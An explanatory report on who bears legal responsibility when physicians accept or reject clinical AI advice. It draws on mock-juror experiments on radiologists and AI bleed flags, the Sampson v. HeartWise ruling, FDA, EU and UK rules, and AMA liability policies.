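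The experiment's error rates are realistic. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 emergency head scans, and 100 of them show a bleed. At the accuracy reported in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the AI would flag 96 of the 100 scans with a bleed and 114 of the 900 without one. About 54% of its flags (114 of 210) and 0.5% of its all-clears (4 of 790) would be wrong.

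At a trial, the radiologist's lawyer could tell the jury that more than half of this AI's flags are false alarms, and the patient's lawyer could reply that it finds 96% of bleeds. Both statements are true, but participants in the experiment heard only the first kind. Disclosing error rates could therefore have a smaller effect in a courtroom, where each side chooses its own figures.

### Reading the scan twice

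Bernstein and colleagues' second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the timing of the radiologist's reading matters. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The treating physician ordered a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that can make a bleed worse. The AI flagged the scan, the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible damage.

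AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports how participants judged two versions of a malpractice case. When the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the plaintiff. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after the flag, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, 74 of 140 (53%) did. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

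The result for double reading is close to the 56% in the first experiment when no AI was involved. This suggests that reading twice may remove most of the penalty, but the second experiment lacked a comparison group without AI to confirm it.

People were more forgiving of a radiologist who missed the same bleed twice, perhaps because they gave credit for the extra effort, or because they cared that the radiologist formed an independent opinion first, as in the two-step workflow. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it changed both the number of readings and whether the first came before the flag. A version with two readings after the flag would show whether a hospital needs to hide the AI's result at first or only ask for a second look.

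The patient in this story suffered the same harm whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. In practice, a second reading may find the bleed, but a radiologist who reopens the scan for two seconds can truthfully record two readings. If hospitals adopt second readings for legal protection, they should also check whether these find anything the first readings missed.

### Earlier experiments on treatment advice

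Before these radiology experiments, the best-known juror study concerned advice about treatment. Legal scholars had warned that physicians who accepted unusual advice from an AI would face a greater risk of lawsuits, because the law favours standard care. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested this with 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as high. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

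Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the US and Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and do not leave the decision to a lay jury.

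| Average rating (higher means more reasonable) | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI's advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

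(The article prints 60.07 for the German physicians' third rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

In the 2020 experiment, physicians were rated 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI supported their choice of dose, whether the dose was standard (5.77 versus 4.55) or unusual (5.09 versus 3.87). Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the rating by only 0.68 points. A physician who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care was therefore rated slightly less reasonable than one who accepted the advice (4.55 versus 5.09), contrary to the scholars' warning.

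By 2023, the AI's support raised US participants' ratings by only 0.42 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the later participants may have distinguished less between the scenarios, since the effect of giving the standard dose also fell, to 0.29. The two studies also recruited people through different companies.

The radiology results suggest that agreeing with the AI may not protect a physician from blame. Neither treatment study included a physician without AI, so neither could show whether agreement lowers blame or disagreement raises it. Bernstein and colleagues included this comparison and found that radiologists were blamed more for disagreeing with a correct flag, but not clearly less for agreeing with a wrong all-clear.

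The decisions also differ. The oncologist had to choose a dose, which jurors could compare with standard care, whereas jurors judging a missed bleed know that the right answer was on the scan. The radiologist can also ask for another test before anyone acts on her reading, an option the oncologist in the story did not have.

### Blame for the hospital and the AI

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked directly about the hospital's responsibility, because mock jurors who must answer yes or no about a radiologist can't say that the hospital was at fault. In their first study, 299 people, mostly in the UK, judged a hospital after a patient was harmed. They held it more responsible when an AI acted alone (average rating 5.80) than when a physician and an AI worked together (5.10), and least responsible when only a physician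 was involved (4.67). They were also more likely to say they would complain or sue when AI was involved.

The second study, with 602 people, varied how the physician worked with the AI. Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works, describes the three arrangements. In "autonomous" collaboration, the AI does the main task and the physician has a limited oversight role. In "sequential" collaboration, the AI produces an answer and the physician reviews it or builds on it. In "interactive" collaboration, the physician makes an independent assessment and incorporates the AI's input.

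| Who made the decision | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

A physician who only supervised or reviewed the AI did little to protect the hospital from blame. When the physician made an independent assessment, people held the hospital about as responsible as if no AI had been used, and they were less likely to complain than when the AI acted alone. The difference in legal action was smaller and could be due to chance (P = .068).

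This fits the *Nature Health* result, since in both experiments people were more lenient when the physician had formed her own view. But participants in this experiment rated only the hospital, and they may have shifted some of the blame to the physician. If so, interactive collaboration would help the hospital's reputation but hurt the physician's. Asking participants to rate both would show whether this happens.

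Cambridge Judge Business School reports a suggestion that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. Presenting it this way is fair if the description is accurate, but a hospital could also call a hurried review collaboration and reduce complaints without making anyone safer.

Some people blame the AI itself, although an AI can't legally be at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign that blame. In cases such as a fake kidnapping and a harmful weight-loss plan, 199 US participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. About 36% gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants about the legal rule and asked them to divide the blame again.

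Suppose a participant first gives the company 50% of the blame, the user 30% and the AI 20%. If the company takes over the AI's share, it has 70%. If the participant divides that share equally between the company and the user, the user's part rises from 30% to 40%, although the user did nothing more than before. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and found it in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it.

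None of their cases involved a physician, so the figures don't carry over directly to a hospital. But a physician is also the user of an AI, and this is one way she could end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. People seem ready to blame her. According to Bettelheim, Patil and colleagues describe the expectations on physicians as superhuman and note that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution.

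### From separate answers to a verdict

Participants in these experiments read a short text online and answered alone. Real jurors discuss the case, which can change the size of an effect. Suppose each member of a 12-person jury is as likely to side with the plaintiff as Bernstein and colleagues' participants were in the brain bleed case. If every jury sided with the plaintiff when at least seven members started out on that side, the plaintiff would win 56% of cases without AI and 92% of cases in which the AI flagged the bleed. The 17-point gap between individuals would become a 36-point gap between juries.

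This is only an illustration, since jurors change their minds and many courts require more than a bare majority. But it shows why 72.9% is not a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit.

Expert witnesses could shrink the gap. An expert for the defence might explain that careful radiologists often miss bleeds like this one, or that the AI often flags harmless calcium deposits. The patient's expert would disagree, and nobody has tested which of them jurors would believe. The German physicians in Tacconelli and colleagues' study give a hint of how experts themselves might judge. They rated the physician's decisions as more reasonable overall than US laypeople did, but they too gave lower ratings when the physician rejected the AI's standard advice. However, they came from academic hospitals and may have had less experience of giving evidence than court-appointed experts.

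### When the radiologist disagrees with a flag

All the radiology scenarios begin after a patient has come to harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician's legal risk depends on two things:

legal risk = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs

The experiments concern only the second. Working out what a radiologist gains from each response to a flag requires knowing how often she is wrong when she disagrees with it.

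Take the 1,000 emergency scans again. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, radiologists missed about 1% of bleeds, and the AI flagged every one that they missed. At that rate, the radiologist would reject 114 false flags and one correct flag, so she would be right in about 114 of 115 disagreements. She has four options for those 115 scans:

| Response to the flag | Bleeds missed | Cost | Mock jurors against her if she misses a bleed |
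|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her reading after one look | 1 | None | 73–75% |
| Read before the flag and again after it | 1, or none if the second look finds it | 115 second looks | 53% |
| Order another test | Probably none | 114 patients have an unneeded test | Not tested |
| Defer and report a bleed | None | 114 patients wrongly reported as bleeding | Not tested |

Reading twice seems to offer the best tradeoff. If a radiologist rereads only the scans where the AI's flag contradicts her first reading, she makes about 12% more readings, and the share of mock jurors who side against her falls by more than 20 percentage points. Bettelheim notes that this depends on whether radiologists can find the time.

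Deferring to the AI is riskier than it looks, because a radiologist who trusts a false flag may wrongly report that a stroke patient is bleeding. That patient may then not get the drug that could have prevented a disability, and could sue too. None of these experiments tested how jurors would judge a radiologist in this situation.

Ordering another test protects a physician better than a second look if the test finds a bleed, and it has almost no downside for her. Baird told Penn State that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up, while everyone who pays for health care bears the expense. Bernstein therefore fears more "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits.

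The juror experiments did not test this prediction. Their participants were laypeople, so the results can't show whether radiologists know about the penalty or would order more scans because of it. There is some reason to expect that they would, since physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differs from an AI's recommendation. But that worry may not lead them to order more scans.

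Researchers could give radiologists the same AI-flagged scans and tell a randomly chosen half that they are protected from liability. If that half ordered fewer tests, the difference would measure the effect of legal fear. The protected radiologists would order their remaining tests for the patient's sake, and some might think finding one bleed justifies 114 unneeded scans. Counting scans before and after a hospital installs an AI would not isolate the effect of legal fear, because a flag can also persuade a radiologist that she might be wrong.

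## Laws, court cases and professional rules on responsibility

Few laws specifically address the legal position of a radiologist who rejects an AI's flag. If a patient is harmed, most courts will apply general rules about professional negligence and defective products. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey of countries in its European region, published in November 2025, in which legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to adopting AI. Only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for errors by AI systems.

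### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues a physician for negligence normally has to prove four things:

1. The physician owed the patient a duty of care, which she does once she is treating them.
2. She fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent physician in her field would have done in the same situation.
3. Her failure caused the harm.
4. The harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

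A careless physician can still win a malpractice suit if the plaintiff cannot prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Suppose a radiologist misses an obvious bleed and the patient dies, but surgery would have saved only 30 of 100 such patients. Under the usual rule, the family must show that her mistake more likely than not caused the death, and a 30% chance of survival is too low to show that. Some US states instead compensate families for the lost chance of survival.

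Under product liability law, a patient harmed by a defective product may not have to prove that anyone was careless. In the US, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. A risk score that hides missing laboratory results might have an unsafe design, and a bleed detector that does badly on children's scans might need a warning. But US courts have often treated software as a service rather than a product, which makes such claims harder. The maker of a medical product usually has to warn the physician rather than the patient. If it clearly tells radiologists that its detector misses small bleeds, it has a good defence against a claim that it failed to warn, while a radiologist who ignored the warning is harder to defend.

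A hospital that supplies a defective product may avoid liability if it took reasonable care. Bloomberg Law's *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital* (2024) describes a man whose wife died after a contaminated infusion. He could bring product claims against the hospital, but the Alabama Supreme Court (2024) ruled that he had to show a breach of the standard of care. If Alabama courts treat AI tools the same way, a patient will have to show that the hospital chose or ran the tool carelessly, not just that the tool gave wrong advice.

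### Four outcomes

The standard of care applies to the physician's conduct, but she normally faces a claim only if harm follows. That gives four outcomes:

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed it | Normally no claim | Liable for resulting harm if a competent physician would not have followed it |
| She rejected it | Liable for resulting harm if a competent physician would have followed it or investigated further | Normally no claim |

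A physician who follows wrong advice can't defend herself just by saying the software recommended it. The AMA's *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely* warns physicians that they can be liable for decisions informed by AI. If an AI recommends penicillin, prescribing it to a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy is negligent, because a competent physician would notice the allergy. But following an AI that wrongly calls a faint tumour harmless may be reasonable if most radiologists would have agreed with it.

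A physician who rejects correct advice from an AI tool is not automatically negligent. An endocrinologist who overrides a tool's correct warning about a thyroid nodule has a good defence if she first checked the nodule properly. Mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who rejected a correct flag, but in law the flag is only one part of what she knew.

Lawsuits reveal little about physicians' habits when decisions turn out well. A physician who accepts every recommendation without reading it will rarely face a claim if the tool is right 99% of the time, but her employer or medical board could still hold her accountable for this habit.

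The standard of care can also discourage physicians from following good but unusual advice. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a patient will do better on twice the customary dose of a drug. If the physician prescribes that dose and the patient suffers a known side effect, she has to explain why she departed from normal practice. She is probably safer in court if she prescribes the customary dose and the patient dies of the disease. The mock jurors in Tobia and colleagues' study were more lenient towards physicians who accepted unusual advice, but a judge or an expert witness may not be.

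This could change as more physicians use AI. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios. Courts usually defer more to physicians' customs than to tugboat owners', but working without a bleed detector may become negligent once most competent radiologists consult one.

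### A heart screening in Alabama

In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia) on who was responsible for a decision that relied partly on software. The program compared test results with set protocols and was not an LLM or an image reader.

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic owned by two family physicians. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and he and his family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic had licensed a screening program of up to 31 tests from a company, HeartWise. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where its staff entered them into software that reported each result as normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

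The report listed the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's physicians read his heart tracing as normal and reviewed the report. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner then told him, in effect, that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

The physician later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. A technician had taken measurements from it, and HeartWise had received only those measurements. People who read a "normal" report can easily assume that someone has looked at the film.

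Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the physicians. HeartWise relied on its licence agreement, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court agreed that her negligence claim against HeartWise failed, for several reasons:

1. Under the licence, HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. Interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and referring patients to a specialist were the physicians' job.
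2. HeartWise could have been at fault for entering data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols, but she had not claimed that it did either, and had no evidence of it.
3. On appeal she argued that the program was badly designed, but she hadn't said so in her complaint, and her experts didn't support it. Her cardiologist said that the program suited people in their 50s and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.
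4. The mistakes she described were mistakes in medical care, which come under a state malpractice law that she accepted did not apply to HeartWise.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives only one reason for the ruling, that the licence left final decisions to doctors. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also cites the case as evidence that contracts can be a useful defence. The licence mattered because it determined which tasks were HeartWise's. But the court accepted that a serious mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it left HeartWise responsible for its data entry and protocols. If an expert had testified that the software should have marked the ultrasound as abnormal, the licence might not have protected the company.

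HeartWise still faced a fraud claim, which the court sent back to the lower court because a jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to have the tests. HeartWise had promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but its lawyers argued that the program was never meant to diagnose. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused Sampson's death.

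The court did not find the physicians negligent either. It sent those claims back too, on the procedural ground that the physicians had never asked the lower court to dismiss them. The case therefore shows how a licence can assign the task of interpreting a report, but not whether the physicians interpreted it badly.

### When decision support escapes device rules

US device law also assigns an important task to the clinician. The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions:

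1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

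The bleed detector fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how well its output is explained. A prescribing alert that names the two conflicting drugs and cites the evidence can qualify as a non-device. An LLM that lists possible diagnoses from a written record might also qualify, depending on how much of the basis for its answer the physician can examine.

In January 2026, the FDA somewhat loosened its guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version generally required software to offer a choice of options. Now the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Clinicians must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA expects developers to explain in plain language how the software works and what data it uses, and to point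 out missing data. The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says that no federal regulator reviews the vast majority of medical AI. Hospitals have to check it themselves, and some can't afford to. The technology company Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In one external study, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The FDA had not cleared the model, because hospitals used it as decision support software.

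### Does independent review work?

The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the advice, but it doesn't require evidence that they catch its errors. Flawed advice still lowered the scores of physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial, even though they had good conditions for reviewing it.

Conditions in a clinic are often worse. A physician who receives 60 recommendations a day and needs two minutes to review the basis for each would spend two hours on review. She will probably review only the recommendations that look odd, and so miss convincing mistakes.

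Some AI errors give the physician nothing to review, as when the sepsis model failed to raise an alert. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) is concerned that even when an AI gives a plausible recommendation, it may be based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify what data it used.

The assumption behind the exemption does have some support. Radiologists did better with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, and warnings about particular recommendations improved physicians' scores. Independent review is therefore most plausible when a specialist has time, sees the original data and is warned where the advice may be wrong. The FDA could test the assumption by asking developers to show that typical users, working at normal speed, reject a reasonable share of wrong recommendations without rejecting too many right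 ones.

The AMA has asked for more than the exemption requires. In a 2025 policy, it said that clinical AI should come with safety and efficacy data, as well as explanations that physicians can interpret and act on. The data matter because an explanation of one recommendation does not show how often the tool is wrong.

Legislatures in 30 states passed 115 measures on AI in 2026, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). One California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI, which puts a duty on the facility as well as the physician. A hospital that lets physicians overrule the AI but schedules no time for them to consider whether they should would seem to violate the spirit of such a law, though a court may find it hard to decide how much time is enough.

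### Oversight and defective software in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret or disregard their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention by name.

Hospitals have duties too. As Cognizant explains, Article 26 requires them to:

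- use the system according to the developer's instructions,
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it,
- monitor how the system works and report serious incidents,
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The legal minimum of six months for keeping records is short for a medical dispute. If an AI fails to mark a tumour and the patient learns of it two years later, a hospital that kept only the minimum may have no record of what the AI showed the radiologist. She would then have to defend her reading without being able to show whether the AI's result matched it.

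These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists separately, including software that decides which emergency patients to treat first, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

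Even then, awareness may not help much, since flawed advice misled the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The duty to monitor seems more useful because it doesn't depend on one physician noticing a problem.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, expressly including software and AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely.

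The directive also limits what a manufacturer can gain from having a physician in the loop. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, and it remains fully liable even if a third party, such as a physician who failed to notice the error, also contributed to the harm. A clause like the one in HeartWise's licence could still help establish what the software was for, but couldn't cancel the patient's claim.

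A patient may be able to claim against the manufacturer only if the physician followed wrong advice; if the physician rejected correct advice, the software worked properly and the patient needs a negligence claim under national law. Wrong advice does not prove a defect, since people are not entitled to expect a detector that finds every bleed. Courts will have to decide whether a tool is defective if it misses one bleed in 25 when radiologists miss one in 20.

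### The UK

In England, a physician isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did, as long as that opinion has a logical basis. Two radiologists could therefore respond differently to the same AI flag and both meet the standard. This test is hard to apply to a new AI tool, because physicians may not yet have an established practice for using it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms in January 2026. Its statements do not bind courts. The draft starts from the point that an AI is not a legal person and so can't be liable. A patient therefore has to claim against a person or organisation, which in a public hospital is usually the physician's employer.

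The EU's new directive doesn't apply in England, where product liability rests on a 1987 law. It is unclear whether that law covers software delivered without a physical product. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue the hospital than the developer over a wrong recommendation from an online AI adviser, even if the developer made the mistake. Lawton and colleagues fear that clinicians in this situation will become "liability sinks", held liable for the AI's mistakes.

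### What the AMA wants

The AMA wants physicians to stay in charge of clinical decisions and other parties to bear more of the liability. In June 2026 its members adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In August it published a framework, AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), with five lasting responsibilities for physicians:

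1. preserving trust through human connection,
2. exercising clinical judgment,
3. leading changes in medical practice,
4. guiding the responsible use of technology,
5. preparing the next generation of physicians.

According to the framework, physicians will give up some tasks, but patients will keep relying on them for accountability that technology alone cannot provide. Physicians will also need to preserve their expertise to oversee the technology. The framework does not specify who should pay when something goes wrong. TechTarget notes that it appeared in the same week as the *JAMA* viewpoint that AI alone will probably outperform physicians, so the profession had an obvious interest in explaining why patients would still need physicians.

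On 13 October, the American Medical Association published non-binding guidance on "agentic" AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes the guidance's four questions: what the AI does, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. Under the guidance, accountability depends on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

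These criteria resemble the philosophers' conditions of control and knowledge, but they can apply to organisations and be met to different degrees. Under these criteria, the hospital and the developer bear most of the accountability for the head scan that waited four hours, because the radiologist had no authority over the order. The answer is less clear when the criteria conflict, for example if the hospital had the authority to switch off the tool but only the developer knew about the fault.

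On 29 October, the AMA followed this with a framework on liability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, which are promises to cover another party's losses. If a hospital has promised to indemnify an AI vendor, and a patient wins $1 million from the vendor, the hospital may have to reimburse the vendor. A law that makes vendors liable therefore achieves little if their contracts make hospitals cover the losses.

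The AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. The AMA says the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product.

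The case for protecting physicians from liability is strong when they had to use a tool and couldn't check its data. It is weaker when they reject correct advice. Suppose an AI correctly flags a bleed, the radiologist dismisses the flag without rechecking the scan, and the patient dies. The software wasn't defective, so the vendor owes nothing. If the law also protected the radiologist, the family might have nobody to seek compensation from. By the AMA's own October criteria, the radiologist should be accountable because she had the authority to decide, controlled the report and had a chance to prevent the harm.

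A narrower law would avoid this. Legislators could specify that rejecting an AI's advice isn't negligent in itself, but leave a physician liable if she fell below the standard of care in some other way, such as by not looking at the scan. She would also have less reason to order a test just because the AI disagreed with her. Whether the AMA's proposal protects patients therefore depends a great deal on how legislators write it.

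Medical boards will have to settle responsibility separately from the courts, because a state board can discipline a physician or take away her licence whether or not a patient sues. On 12 November, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) lists the forum's themes as modernizing oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. KFF reports that the federation had convened a workgroup in early October to begin developing recommendations for boards overseeing the use of clinical AI.

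### Hospitals and manufacturers

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because many are too opaque for a hospital to find their flaws. An AMA resolution quotes the American Hospital Association as asking for standards that keep developers responsible for a tool's integrity after its release, and asking that clinicians stay involved in decisions when algorithms may affect care. Hospitals have a financial reason to prefer that developers do the monitoring, since it costs money and an identified flaw could become evidence against the hospital. Keeping a clinician involved can protect patients, but Elish warns that it also leaves a named person to blame.

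AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Manufacturers have a stake in this, since a company that has to track every hospital's results pays for the work and may find faults that it then has to fix. But it is reasonable to match monitoring to risk, because a program that formats discharge letters doesn't need the same surveillance as one that recommends chemotherapy.

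These positions leave unclear who should do the monitoring. Hospitals say they can't see inside the tool, and a manufacturer often can't see what happened to the patient. For example, a developer may know that it changed the software in March, while only the hospital knows that missed bleeds rose from two a month to six in April. Neither can connect the two without the other's information. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations that place most of the work on individual facilities, according to Harvard Gazette. Cohen and his colleagues consider the recommendations a good start but want to lighten the burden, especially on small hospital systems.
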